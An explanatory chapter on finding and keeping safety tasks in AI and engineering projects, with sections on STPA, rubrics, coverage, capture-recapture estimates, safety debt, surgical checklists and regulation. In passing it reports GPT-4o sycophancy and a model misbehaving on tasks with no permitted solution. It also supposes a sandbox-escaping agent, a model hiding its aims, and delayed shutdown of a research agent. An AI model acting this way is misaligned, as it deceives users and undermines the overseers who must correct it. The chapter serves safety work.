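The five ways of missing a task help in choosing a remedy, but real cases can fit more than one. Whether a task had been listed can depend on which list an investigator checks, as with sycophancy at OpenAI and pedestrians away from crossings at Uber. Both problems arose more because the company failed to connect what its different parts knew than because it lacked imagination.

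Some omissions are deliberate. OpenAI overruled its testers, and Uber switched off the Volvo's automatic emergency braking. Better records would have helped others challenge these decisions, but checking only for forgotten tasks would not have found them.

The scheme also doesn't fit tasks that are done badly. Anthropic's July search covered much of the right material and led to action, but missed an incident. In Anthropic's training process, human reviewers wrongly dismissed some warnings about faulty environments, so the company acted on the results but made the wrong decision. To catch such failures, a team needs to check the quality of the work, for example by having a second person review a sample of the dismissed warnings.

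The cases can't show which kind of omission is most common. They are well documented because something went wrong, and a company that misses a safety task without harming anyone seldom has a reason to publish an account of it. Some of the accounts are also more independent than others, since the NTSB is a government agency, while OpenAI and Anthropic were describing their own mistakes.

### Hindsight makes omissions look obvious

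Hindsight bias is the tendency to overestimate, after learning an outcome, how predictable it was. Someone who reads about the Tempe crash already knows which pedestrian, operator and part of the software design mattered, but Uber's managers had to pick these out beforehand from everything else that could have gone wrong.

Managers also felt safe because of their experience on the route, which is understandable, but that experience was too limited to justify their confidence. Uber's test cars had driven the route about 50,000 times, and the NTSB found no record of any pedestrian being injured on that stretch of road in the previous ten years. With no injuries in 50,000 passes, we can be 95 per cent confident only that the rate was below about one in 17,000 passes. At 400 passes a day, that would still allow an injury about every six weeks.

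The same bias can affect how we read the testers' remarks about GPT-4o. They look like a clear warning now that the outcome is known, but testers may also have felt uneasy about updates that turned out to be harmless. The remarks would have carried little information if testers said similar things about four in five updates, but ignoring them would have been much harder to defend if testers had never said such things before. OpenAI has not published how often testers made similar remarks about other updates.

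It is fairer to judge an omission by what people knew at the time and how much work the missing task would have taken. Several omissions still look avoidable by this standard. OpenAI had already written down that its models should not be sycophantic, Uber was already training its operators to watch for pedestrians away from crossings, and Anthropic had told its models that the environments were closed, which was easy to check. It is much less clear that anyone should have foreseen the exact combination of conditions that Anthropic's audits missed.

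After a failure, developers may also fix only that failure, because it is the easiest one to add to a checklist. Anthropic has added a test in which the exercise is misconfigured and has no permitted solution, but it expects its evaluations still have other gaps.

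## Methods for finding missing safety tasks

Adding a test after each failure closes only the gaps that have already caused problems. To find the others, a team can analyse how its system could become unsafe, compare its work with a rubric drawn from other projects, trace each hazard to a task and an owner, or estimate how many hazards it has not listed. These methods mostly address one of the five ways to miss a task, which is that nobody listed it, though tracing also reveals missing owners and outdated evidence.

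### Hazard analysis with STPA

Older methods of hazard analysis mostly divide a system into components and examine how each could fail. They can miss accidents in which every component works as designed. *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) gives the example of the Mars Polar Lander, whose legs produced false sensor signals as they unfolded. This was expected behaviour, but nobody had put it in the software requirements. The software interpreted the signals as a touchdown and shut down the engines 40 metres above the surface.

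STPA, or System-Theoretic Process Analysis, treats safety as a problem of control. A controller can be a person, a team or a program. It gives commands, known as control actions, and receives feedback about what happened. The analysts start with a description of the system and the people who run it, and then take four steps:

1. They list the losses they want to prevent and the hazards that could lead to them.
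2. They draw a diagram of the controllers, their control actions and the feedback they receive.
3. They ask how each control action could lead to a hazard.
4. They work out why that might happen.

In step 3, analysts consider four kinds of unsafe control action. A controller may fail to give a needed action, give one that causes a hazard, give it at the wrong time or in the wrong order, or stop it too soon or continue it too long. The first kind matters most for task coverage because checking for it makes analysts look for something that would leave no trace.

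The same questions apply to a development process. Suppose a release manager can hold back any version of the hypothetical pneumonia classifier, and the team has listed one hazard, that a new version misses more pneumonia cases than the old one. The control action is her decision to hold back a version.

| Kind of unsafe control action | Example | Safety task it suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Not given when needed | She does not hold version 4, although the test on portable X-ray machines used version 3 | Check that every result belongs to the version about to go out |
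| Given, and causes a hazard | She holds version 5, which repairs a fault that makes version 4 miss cases | Compare the risk of waiting with the risk of releasing |
| Wrong time or order | She holds version 4 after two hospitals have installed it | Block installation until she has decided |
| Stopped too soon or continued too long | She lifts the hold when the developers have retrained the model, before anyone repeats the test | Require a new test result before lifting a hold |

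The hazard on the team's list doesn't cover holding back a repair, because the danger then comes from the old version. Leveson and Thomas advise analysts to treat such a mismatch as a sign that a hazard may be missing. The team should add the hazard that a known fault could stay in use.

In step 4, the team asks why the manager might fail to hold version 4. Perhaps the test report doesn't give a version number, or she can't overrule a sales director who has promised a date. Fixing these problems is also safety work, but a list of tests for the model would probably omit it.

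Leveson and Thomas call their list of four kinds of unsafe control action provably complete, but the list doesn't cover the situations in which these errors occur, so analysts still have to think of cases such as portable X-ray machines. The diagram can also be incomplete. For instance, people who assumed that the environment for Anthropic's cybersecurity evaluations was closed might have left the internet connection out of the diagram.

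### What STPA has found

*Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (Mylius, 2025) reports that the safety frameworks of frontier AI companies mention workshops, internal discussions and expert forecasts as ways to identify hazards, but no systematic method. Mylius applied STPA to a published sketch of a safety case for an AI agent that does research inside an AI company. The example covers one of 18 hazards and works out the causes of four unsafe control actions.

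In one scenario, the responsible team detects a serious incident but delays shutting the agent down. The analysis traces the delay to pressure to finish important research, security staff who lack the authority to insist on a shutdown, and a mistaken belief that closer monitoring will be enough. Testing the model would not reveal any of these causes. Tasks that could address them include deciding in advance who may order a shutdown and rehearsing the shutdown.

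Mylius concludes that STPA can find causes that an unstructured analysis may miss. His example makes this plausible, but it isn't a fair comparison of methods, because the original sketch wasn't meant to be exhaustive and nobody spent the same amount of time analysing the scenario another way. Mylius accepts that other systematic methods might have found the same causes.

Leveson and Thomas make the much stronger claim that, in many comparisons, STPA found every cause that older methods found, identified many more, and used far fewer resources. They also report that in some cases only STPA found the cause of an accident that the analysts did not know had happened. This is a good test because the analysts couldn't work backwards from the accident. But Leveson developed STPA, and the handbook gives no figures for these comparisons, only a reference to workshop presentations.

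The cost is also uncertain. Mylius describes a pilot at Google in which two engineers, working part-time for five months, found defects in an online service. Fixing them earlier would probably have prevented at least four major incidents. The result is encouraging, though the pilot concerned reliability, and Thomas co-wrote Google's account of it. Mylius also argues that early analysis saves money overall because late defects cost far more to fix, but the evidence for that is weak.

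The results of STPA may depend on who does the analysis. *Developing STPA Scenarios* (Thomas, 2025) presents a more formal version of step 4. This version makes the analysis more rigorous and repeatable and often catches previously unknown flaws, but it has more rules and takes longer to teach.

Mylius suggests that a company let one or two people apply STPA to a single threat, record the time they spend, and compare their list with the hazards the company already knows. Giving a second group the same time to hold the usual workshops would make the test more informative, since any fresh look at a system is likely to find something.

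### The ML Test Score

A rubric gives a team a ready-made list of tasks, so the team doesn't have to work out every task itself. In *The ML Test Score* (2017), Breck, Cai and colleagues published 28 tests, seven in each of four areas, based on Google's experience with machine-learning products such as ad-click prediction systems. A team gets half a point for doing a test by hand and circulating the documented results, and a full point if a system runs the test automatically and repeatedly. The final score is the lowest of the four area totals. The scores in this table are invented.

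| Area | Example of a test | Score out of 7 |
|---|---|---|
| Data | Inputs match written expectations, such as an adult height between one and ten feet | 5 |
| Model development | The model works well enough for each important group of cases | 4 |
| Infrastructure | The team can quickly return to an earlier version | 6 |
| Monitoring | Inputs have the same values in training and in live use | 1 |

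The team's final score is 1, the lowest of its scores in the four areas (5, 4, 6 and 1). On the published scale, this means there may be serious holes in the system's reliability. The average, 4, would indicate strong automated testing and monitoring. Using the lowest score also shows the team where to work next. Automating two more monitoring tests would raise the final score to 3, while perfect scores in the other three areas would leave it at 1.

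Breck and colleagues went through the rubric with 36 teams at Google. No more than 80 per cent of the teams had adopted any one test. One team found a thousand-line file of untested code that prepared its model's inputs. Another realised it had no way to detect if its worldwide service gave poor predictions in a single country. A speech team was confident its system could not be biased, because it handled only "vectors of numbers", until the interviewers asked how well the system worked for African American Vernacular English.

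Several teams also assumed that a larger team supplying their data would catch any problems with it. But a supplier's checks may not cover what a particular model needs, so a task can easily end up without an owner.

The interviews are good evidence that a list of questions can reveal omissions even to experienced teams. They are weaker evidence for the score itself, because Breck and colleagues compared the scale with people's general impressions of Google's systems and did not report whether teams with higher scores had fewer failures. All tests also count equally, so a team can get 3 points for monitoring by automating the three easiest tests, without checking for differences between training and live inputs. Such differences had caused problems for many teams at Google, yet this was one of the tests teams did least often.

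A rubric also fits some systems better than others. Teams working only with images or audio thought many of the data tests did not apply to them. One group trained its model on labels from a simple set of rules, and the rubric had no test for those rules. The rubric also predates today's chatbots and coding agents, and has no questions about whether a model takes actions without permission. People still use the format, and Costa (2026) cites it in *The Deployment Wall* as a forerunner of his own rubric for companies choosing an AI platform.

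### Tracing hazards to tasks

A traceability table lists a team's own hazards and links each one to a requirement, a task, the evidence and an owner. AMLAS builds similar links into a safety case. This table is for version 4 of the pneumonia classifier.

| Hazard | Requirement | Task | Evidence | Owner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong labels hide missed cases | At most 5% of pneumonia images carry a healthy label | A panel rereads a sample | 1.5% in the latest sample | Data lead |
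| The model misses cases on portable machines | It detects at least 95% of them | Test on portable images | 96%, but for version 3 | Test lead |
| The hospital buys different machines | Retest before using their images | Review each equipment change | None | Nobody |
| Doctors stop checking images marked healthy | None | None | None | Nobody |

Only the hazard of wrong labels has a complete row. For the others, the table shows an outdated test, a task without an owner, and a hazard that nobody has turned into a requirement. The team can also read the table from right to left to find tests that don't belong to any hazard. Such a test may be unnecessary, or the team may have had a good reason for it and forgotten to record the hazard.

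The team can also use the table to measure task coverage. Suppose the project requires 40 tasks and the team has done 34 of them, including 30 on the version it is about to release. Coverage is 85 per cent if tasks done on any version count, and 75 per cent if only those done on the release version count. The hospital will use the release version, so 75 per cent is the relevant figure.

Even with a strict rule, someone can raise the coverage figure by removing tasks from the list. If a manager declares five of the unfinished tasks irrelevant, coverage rises from 75 per cent (30 out of 40) to 86 per cent (30 out of 35) without any more safety work. Some of the five may really be irrelevant, which is why ISO/IEC 5338 calls for a written justification. A reviewer should see the original total as well as the percentage.

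Percentages also treat every task as equally important. Ten missing tasks could be ten minor document checks or include the only test for a fatal error. Reporting coverage for each hazard helps, for the same reason that Breck and colleagues use the lowest score.

### Coverage-driven verification

Some hazards appear only when several conditions occur together, and there may be far too many combinations to list in a table with one row per hazard. Chip designers have a similar problem because a chip can receive more combinations of inputs than anyone could test. They use coverage-driven verification, which engineers have also applied to self-driving vehicles.

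Engineers first choose the dimensions that matter, which for a vehicle might be the manoeuvre, the surrounding traffic and the weather. Each combination of values, such as turning left in heavy traffic and rain, is a bucket. Software generates tests and checks the results, and a coverage map records which buckets the tests have reached. The engineers then aim new tests at the empty buckets.

Developers could use the same method for AI alignment. The dimensions might be the type of action requested, who requests it and how the model should respond. Six types of action, four types of requester and three types of correct response give 72 buckets. If tests cover 60 of them, coverage is 83 per cent, and the developers record the other 12 as remaining risk. Whoever approves the release can then see which buckets are untested.

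After a failure, the developers would return to the last known good version of the model, try a repair, and test it under further training. They would also generalize from the failure. For example, if a model misbehaved because its task had no permitted solution, they would add "whether the task can be solved" as a new dimension and test it in combination with the others. This is better than adding only the case that failed, since the next failure will probably differ in some detail.

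Adding a dimension can reduce coverage. Suppose the developers realise that task length matters and choose five lengths to test, which raises the number of buckets from 72 to 360. If all the earlier tests used short tasks, they cover only 60 of these, so coverage falls from 83 per cent to 17 per cent. The earlier map was accurate, but it left out task length, which turned out to matter for OpenAI's long-running model.

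The case for using this method on AI alignment rests on an imperfect analogy with chip engineering. Chip engineers usually have a precise specification to check results against, which developers of frontier models lack. A model can also respond differently to the same request, so a few tests in a bucket can easily miss a rare failure. Repeated retraining is also expensive. The method seems best suited to finding unusual failures in a model that mostly behaves well. A capable model that deliberately hid its aims would be a harder problem, closer to those in computer security.

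### Estimating the hazards nobody listed

None of these methods shows how many hazards are still missing. Biologists have a similar problem when they count wild animals. They catch, mark and release some, then count the marked animals in a second catch. If most of the second catch is marked, the population is probably small. *Capture-recapture in software inspections after 10 years research* dates the use of this method for software inspections to 1992.

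Suppose two independent teams analyse the same system. One finds 20 hazards, the other finds 15, and 10 are on both lists. The team with 15 found half of the other team's hazards. If it also found half of all the hazards there are, the total must be about 30:

20 × 15 / 10 = 30

Together the teams know of 25 hazards, since 20 + 15 counts the shared ones twice. About 5 therefore remain unseen.

The calculation assumes that one team's finding a hazard doesn't change the other team's chance of finding it. This assumption fails when the teams think alike. If they had the same training and read the same incident reports, they might share 14 hazards instead of 10, and the estimate would fall to 20 × 15 / 14, or about 21. The teams would already know of 21 hazards between them, so they would conclude that they had found nearly everything, even though the large overlap came from their similar backgrounds.

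The estimate can be too low even if the teams never speak to each other, because some hazards are easier to find than others. Suppose a system has 30 hazards. Both teams find all 15 obvious ones, and each team has a one-in-five chance of finding each of the 15 obscure ones. On average, each team finds 18 hazards, and 15.6 of these are found by both. The formula then gives a total of about 21, nine fewer than the true number.

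Teams that specialise in different areas cause the opposite error. If one team looks mainly at the model and the other at the hospital's staff, they will find few of the same hazards and the estimate will be too high. Together, they may still find more hazards than two similar teams would. A company that mainly wants to find hazards should choose teams with different specialisms, even though this makes the estimate less reliable.

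Someone also has to decide which of the two teams' hazards are the same. One team may write "misses pneumonia" and the other "misses pneumonia in children". If a stricter reader counts 8 shared hazards instead of 10, the estimated total rises from 30 to 37.5, and the estimated number that neither team found rises from 5 to 10.5.

In *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Capture-Recapture Models for Estimating Software Defect Content*, Briand, El-Emam and colleagues (2001) tested several versions of the method on eight requirements documents, each with 15 to 29 known defects. Professionals at NASA, working separately, had inspected the documents. The researchers combined the inspectors' results into groups of different sizes and compared the estimates with the real totals.

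The estimates were generally too low, and no version was satisfactory with fewer than four inspectors. The version that Briand and colleagues recommend, which allows for some defects being harder to find, still had a median error of −27 per cent with three inspectors. It did better with four or five, though individual estimates varied a lot. If hazard analysis is similar, two teams are too few for a reliable estimate, and four independent teams would be expensive.

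*An Experimental Evaluation of Capture-Recapture in Software Inspections* (1995) also found that capture-recapture underestimated the number of defects, and that a correction based on experience improved the estimates. *Evaluation of capture-recapture models* used requirements documents from a university course that contained naturally occurring defects. Its estimates were too low after one inspection and too high after two, but they still helped in deciding whether to inspect again.

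*Evaluating Capture-Recapture Models with Two Inspectors* (El-Emam and Laitenberger, 1999) points out that a wrong estimate of the total number of defects can still lead to the right decision. Suppose a company wants its inspections to find at least 57 per cent of defects. The inspectors find 20 out of 30, but the capture-recapture method estimates a total of only 24. The company thinks they found 83 per cent when they found 67 per cent, but the inspection passes either way. If they had found only 15, the same estimate would give 62.5 per cent, and the company would accept an inspection that had found only half the defects.

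El-Emam and Laitenberger simulated 48,000 inspections and found that a version of the formula designed for small numbers led to the best decisions with two inspectors. For the two teams in the example, it gives an estimate of about 29.5 instead of 30, so the choice of formula matters much less here than whether the teams think alike.

All this evidence concerns defects in documents and code. Hazards are harder to count, and nobody has a complete list of a frontier model's hazards that could be used to check or correct an estimate. A low estimate is therefore a poor reason to stop looking, though a high one is still a good reason to continue.

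### Coverage of an incomplete list

Suppose the project's 40 required tasks came from the 25 hazards that the two teams know about, an average of 1.6 tasks per hazard. If there are actually 30 hazards and the other five need as many tasks on average, the project requires 48 tasks. The 30 tasks done on the release version are then 62.5 per cent of the total instead of 75 per cent. The estimate gives only the number of unseen hazards, so the team has to search again before it can do the missing eight tasks. The search should preferably include people who know things the first two teams didn't, such as the nurses who use the portable machines.

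A target for coverage can discourage the search for missing tasks. If the nurses identify hazards that require ten more tasks, measured coverage falls from 75 per cent to 60 per cent, although the system is no more dangerous than before. A manager who has promised 80 per cent would then have to finish ten more tasks instead of two.

For a time, all of these methods may miss a hazard that depends on an ability no earlier model had. The hazard may be missing from the rubric, the diagram and both teams' lists. It would then not affect the overlap between the lists, so the estimate of unseen hazards would leave it out too.

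## Keeping safety tasks from being dropped

A team that finds a missing safety task still has to do it. Often everyone agrees that the task matters, but the team postpones it from one release to the next. Eventually nobody remembers that the team released the system on the understanding that it would do the task later.

### Recording deferred work

The term "safety debt" comes from a drone project at the University of Notre Dame. Cleland-Huang and Vierhauser, in *Discovering, Analyzing, and Managing Safety Stories in Agile Projects*, define it as the safety obligations a team leaves unmet because it prioritized getting a working release out. They treat it as a form of technical debt.

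Their system, Dronology, controls several small drones at once for emergency services. It was supposed to fly up to 50 drones at a time and always keep them at least 3 metres apart. Flying several drones together was easier than making collision avoidance reliable, which needed repeated prototypes and changes to the architecture. The team temporarily banned overlapping flight routes and went on with its field tests, leaving the unfinished collision avoidance as safety debt.

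The team could track this because it had recorded which features depended on which safety requirements. At the end of each sprint, it checked whether every requirement linked to a working feature was finished and properly tested. If any was not, the release was unsafe for normal use. In this example debt record, the hazard, the missing work and the temporary limit come from the project, and the other entries are invented.

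| Entry | Example |
|---|---|
| Hazard | Two drones collide and fall on bystanders |
| Work still owed | Collision avoidance that keeps drones 3 metres apart |
| Temporary limit | Flight routes must not overlap |
| Owner | The engineer in charge of flight control |
| Review date | The end of the next sprint |
| Limit stops working if | Drones start choosing their own routes |

The last entry is easy to forget, because a new feature can undermine a safeguard that nobody has touched. When firefighters asked to launch drones from a boat, the team noticed a conflict with an existing command that sent a drone back to its launch point. The boat would probably have moved by the time the drone returned, so the drone would land in the water. Even if the boat stayed still, a small positioning error could bring the drone down on someone in it. The team allowed launches from the boat, moved the landing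 point to the river bank, and deferred boat landings.

Some temporary measures are much weaker than a ban on overlapping routes. During one test, a new operator had her throttle fully down when the software handed her control, and the drone fell 30 metres and broke. The team added a requirement that a drone hover in place after a handover, but had no good way to meet it yet, so it trained operators to check the throttle. The team accurately recorded the training in the safety case as a short-term measure, since a nervous operator may still forget to check.

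Wallich and Douglas (2026) propose extending the concept of safety debt to AI systems and describing it in terms of principal, interest and exposure. In the drone project, the principal would be the work of building collision avoidance. The interest would be the extra redesign needed because other features now assume there is no collision avoidance, and the exposure would be the harm a collision could do in the meantime. Keeping these apart is useful because they can differ greatly in size. A test that takes one afternoon has a tiny principal, but the exposure from skipping it may be enormous if it is the only check for a fatal error.

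### How long a gap can stay open

Wallich and Douglas also propose a test for whether a team can contain the harm from an open gap. It can do so only if

time to harm > time to detect + time to respond

Their example is a chatbot that becomes an agent with tools. The figures here are invented. Suppose a company has put off testing how its customer-service chatbot handles deceptive requests. The chatbot can only write answers, and customers take at least 24 hours to act on them. Monitoring finds a bad answer within 2 hours, and staff need another 3 to contact the customer, so the company can usually correct a mistake before the customer acts on it.

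The company then lets the chatbot close customers' accounts, which takes a few seconds. Detection and response still take 5 hours, so the harm is done long before anyone can stop it. The entry for the missing test in the debt record may look the same, but the reason for tolerating the gap no longer holds. The company could run the test, remove the chatbot's access to the tool, or hold every closure for 24 hours so that the time to harm is again longer than the time needed to detect and respond.

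The times should be close to the worst case. If detection usually takes 2 hours but takes 30 in one case out of 20, the average still looks acceptable, and the company will miss some of the harm. A gap that nobody monitors fails the test. One of Anthropic's incidents in 2026 went unnoticed for about seven months, and even a fast response could not have made up for that delay.

OpenAI's replay of the Hugging Face attack would pass, because the alert came more than 30 hours before the breach. An agent that could delete a company's files within a minute of leaving its sandbox would fail. This is still a proposal. Its main weakness is that developers have to estimate the time to harm before they have seen the harm, and they are likely to get it wrong for a model with new abilities.

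### What makes a task hard to skip

A debt record only helps if somebody acts on it. In the earlier example, a developer gained by skipping a safety test because the chance of discovery was only 10 per cent. With an automatic block, the release software rejects any version that lacks a result for the required test, so the omission is always discovered. The software should also check that the result belongs to the version being released.

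Blocks need an override, because a team may have to release an urgent repair. The override should require a written reason and a second person's approval, and it should expire after a few days. Someone should also count the overrides, because 3 in 200 releases are probably real emergencies, while 60 would mean the block has become a formality.

A block can confirm that a test ran, but not that the test was good. It helps little with work such as a hazard analysis, where the software can only check that a file exists. Those tasks depend on people, so Cleland-Huang and Vierhauser give them a named owner, the Safety Master. This person leads the hazard analyses, makes sure the safety requirements get into the schedule, and has the final say on whether the product is safe enough to release. They created the role so that safety would not be neglected to meet delivery deadlines.

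An owner also needs time to do the work. When the Notre Dame team prepared for a public river-rescue demonstration, it planned three sprints with a total capacity of 90 points (its unit of effort) and set aside 48 for testing. It kept optional features for the last sprint so it could drop them if new hazards appeared. During the first sprint, the team visited the river and found that the take-off area was so narrow that a slightly inaccurate landing could tip a drone into the water. The team could deal with this early in the second sprint without moving the demonstration date.

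The Safety Master still works within the team, and at Notre Dame that team had a demonstration to deliver. An **independent reviewer** is somebody whose pay, promotion and daily relationships do not depend on releasing on time. At Uber, by contrast, the head of operations was also the safety manager. The leaders who decide on OpenAI's releases are also responsible for its revenue, though a board committee oversees them. However, outsiders know less about the system and can miss things that any of its developers would notice. The reviewer for the Nimrod aircraft was independent and still let a bad safety case through. A reasonable division is for the team to do the task and for an outsider to have the power to block the release.

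An **expiry date** on evidence protects against changes that nobody reports. If a hospital replaces its X-ray machines without telling the developers, no change review will start. A test result that expires after six months at least limits how long the developers can rely on it. But repeating forty two-day tasks every six months would take 160 working days a year. It makes more sense to set short expiry dates for results that depend on things outside the team's control, such as users and equipment, and to keep the others valid until the model or its data change.

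The evidence for this approach is thin. Cleland-Huang and Vierhauser describe one medium-sized project of their own, with no comparison project, and say they cannot claim that their process works elsewhere. These devices also do not help with a task that nobody has listed. The Notre Dame team identified 66 potential hazards for the river rescue in a two-and-a-half-hour brainstorming session with six people, but did not notice the narrow take-off area until they visited the site.

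### What happened with surgical checklists

Surgery has much better measurements of what happens when people have to confirm safety steps. Haynes, Weiser and colleagues (2009), in *A Surgical Safety Checklist to Reduce Morbidity and Mortality*, tested a 19-item list from the World Health Organization in eight hospitals, from Seattle to Ifakara in Tanzania. The operating team goes through the list aloud before the anaesthetic, before the first cut, and before the patient leaves the room. They check, for example, that they have the right patient, have given antibiotics in time, and are not missing a sponge.

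The researchers followed 3,733 patients before the hospitals introduced the list and 3,955 afterwards. Deaths fell from 1.5 to 0.8 per cent, and major complications from 11 to 7 per cent.

These are huge effects for a paper checklist, and more consistent use of basic safety steps probably doesn't explain all of them. Haynes and colleagues recorded whether each patient received all six of these steps. The share rose from 34.2 to 56.7 per cent, so an additional 22.5 patients in every 100 received the full set. If those patients accounted for the whole fall in deaths, their risk of death must have dropped by about 3 percentage points (0.7 divided by 0.225), which is twice the average risk before the checklist. The checklist also required teams to introduce themselves and discuss what might go wrong, which the researchers could not measure. Chance may have contributed too, since the rates correspond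 to fewer than 100 deaths in total.

A much larger test followed in Ontario, which from July 2010 required hospitals to report publicly how often they used a surgical checklist. *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada* (Urbach, Govindarajan and colleagues, 2014) compared the three months before and the three months after 101 hospitals introduced a checklist, with more than 100,000 operations in each period. More than a third of these hospitals had started using one in April 2010.

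| Measure | Eight hospitals, before | Eight hospitals, after | Ontario, before | Ontario, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deaths | 1.5% | 0.8% | 0.71% | 0.65% |
| Complications | 11.0% | 7.0% | 3.86% | 3.82% |

Neither Ontario change was statistically significant, but the checklists may still have had an effect. The results are compatible with anything from a 20 per cent fall in the odds of death to a 3 per cent rise, which rules out a fall close to the halving that Haynes and colleagues found. If the small measured fall was real, it meant about 60 fewer deaths in three months.

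### Why the two studies disagree

Ontario's hospitals may have ticked the boxes without doing the checks. They reported using the list in at least 98 per cent of operations after June 2010, and the reports usually came from a coordinator such as an operating-room nurse. Dr Leape, of the Harvard School of Public Health, wrote an editorial on the study, which The Hospitalist covered under the headline *Self-reported ‘100%’ compliance unlikely*. Urbach and colleagues describe a Dutch hospital where staff fully completed the list in only 39 per cent of operations after it became compulsory.

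Deaths in the Dutch hospital fell only among patients whose checklists were complete. Urbach and colleagues think selection explains much of this difference, which would make it weaker evidence that completing the checklist prevents deaths. A team rushing a dying patient into surgery is less likely to finish the checklist, and that patient is more likely to die whether or not the checklist is finished.

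The hospitals also prepared differently. In the eight-hospital study, each site had a local leader, support from management, information about its own weaknesses, and a full-time data collector. Ontario required no formal team training, but 97 of the 101 hospitals ran some kind of educational programme, so the difference was one of degree. *Postoperative Adverse Events Inconsistently Improved*, a review of 25 studies, includes an American programme with team training, monitoring and coaching. Deaths did not fall (0.9 per cent before and 1 per cent after), but infections after bowel surgery roughly halved, so training may help with some harms and not others.

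Ontario's patients were also at lower risk, so there were fewer deaths to prevent. About 61 per cent of them went home the same day, compared with about 10 per cent in the eight hospitals. But lower risk can't be the whole explanation, because Urbach and colleagues also found no significant fall in deaths among emergency patients, whose risk of death was over 4 per cent.

Finally, the first study may have overstated the effect. It had no comparison group, the staff knew that researchers were watching, and hospitals that see an improvement are more likely to publish than those that don't. In its four high-income hospitals, the closest match to Ontario, deaths fell from 0.9 to 0.6 per cent, a drop that was not statistically significant. According to Urbach and colleagues, no randomised trial had shown by 2014 that the checklist worked.

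The checklist probably has a modest effect that depends on people using it as a reason to talk to each other. A rule can make a hospital report that the conversation took place, but it can't ensure that the conversation was useful. Berry, Edmondson and colleagues, in *Proceedings from the 10th Annual Conference on the Science of Dissemination*, describe a later programme in South Carolina based on this view. Hospitals joined voluntarily, and each formed a leadership team of clinicians and executives to change how its surgical teams behaved.

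Work on AI checklists suggests the same, although nobody has measured their outcomes as researchers have for surgical checklists. In 2020, Michael Madaio and colleagues designed a fairness checklist with 48 people who worked on AI products. Many relied on individual colleagues to raise fairness problems, and those colleagues often had little support. The participants thought a checklist could give such colleagues something official to point to, but they also worried that it would reduce a difficult judgement to a procedure. The study didn't test whether using a checklist makes a product fairer.

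For software, the surgical results matter most for tasks that need judgement, such as hazard analysis, because a release system cannot confirm that anyone thought hard about the hazards. For automatic tests, the system can confirm that 5,000 of them ran on version 4 without relying on a person's report.

### What the law requires

Pressure can also come from laws and outside codes, which differ in whether they require a task, a document, or proof that the task worked.

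| Rule | Tasks | Documents | Proof that the tasks worked |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Risk management through the whole life cycle; tests against measures set beforehand | Technical documentation; a written quality management system | Partly, through an assessment that the provider can often do itself |
| EU code of practice, general-purpose models | Evaluation and reduction of severe risks | A safety framework; a report on each model | Partly, because the report must justify accepting the remaining risk |
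| California's SB 53 | Those that the developer's own framework promises | A published framework; a report with each new frontier model | No |
| New York's RAISE Act | Broadly as in California | Broadly as in California | No |

The EU AI Act has the most direct requirements for safety tasks, but its duties for high-risk systems will now not apply until 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring, and 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. The voluntary code of practice, from July 2025, gives developers of general-purpose models a way to show that they meet the Act's separate duties for such models.

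SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to write, publish and follow their own safety frameworks, and the state can fine a developer that breaks its framework. Turning these promises into obligations is a real gain, but it also gives developers a reason to keep them vague, because a commitment to "appropriate" testing is much harder to break than a commitment to test every model for two weeks. The RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Illinois is due to add audits from 2028, which could come closer to proof of compliance if the auditors repeat some of the tests instead of only reading the records.

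Laws can also require developers to report failures. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* states that OpenAI informed both the European AI Office and the public after the Hugging Face attack. It contrasts this with assessments that US state laws may be poorly equipped for similar events. Incident reports help regulators learn which task was missing, but usually after the harm has happened.

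The dispute over Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro shows how hard it is for outsiders to tell whether a company has skipped a safety task or just hasn't published the document that reports it. Google made the model available in March 2025 without a model card, which describes a model and its test results, and published one about three weeks later. It said the release was experimental and that it had already tested the model for safety. That August, 60 British politicians accused the company of breaking commitments it had made at an international summit in Seoul the year before. Google DeepMind replied that it was keeping its commitments and that outside testers, including the UK's AI Security Institute, had checked the model.

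If Google's account is right, it tested the model on time but published the model card late. That is a much smaller failure than releasing an untested model, but for three weeks nobody outside the company could have told which had happened. Part of the argument was also about whether an experimental version counts as a release. A rule requiring the card before anyone outside the company gets access would settle that question, and a company could enforce it with the same kind of automatic block it uses for tests.

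### When compulsory tasks become paperwork

Ontario is good evidence for the objection that compulsory tasks turn into paperwork, because reported compliance was nearly perfect but outcomes hardly changed. Paperwork can also do harm, because it takes time that people could spend looking for hazards, and a complete file reassures managers who might otherwise have asked questions.

A team under pressure drops voluntary work first, so making the tasks voluntary would not solve this. It is more useful to change what the team must report. A team can answer "Have you tested the model on portable X-ray machines?" by ticking a box, but "How many of the 200 pneumonia cases from portable machines did version 4 miss, and which ones?" is difficult to answer without doing the test. A reviewer can also repeat a small random sample of tasks, which takes little effort and makes it risky to falsify a record.

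A company can test work that depends on judgement by planting known faults. Suppose it slips 20 faulty training environments into its reviewers' queue and they catch 12. The review then finds about 60 per cent of faults like these, although a log would show only that 100 per cent of the reviews were completed. This would have been a good way to discover that Anthropic's reviewers were dismissing correct warnings. The planted faults have to be realistic, and somebody must remove them before training starts.

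Some compulsory tasks should be dropped. If a form has never changed a decision and nobody can name the hazard it addresses, it is probably a waste of time. The same reasoning is dangerous for checks on rare disasters, which may find nothing for years because nothing has gone wrong. Planting a fault helps here too, since it shows whether the check would detect a problem.
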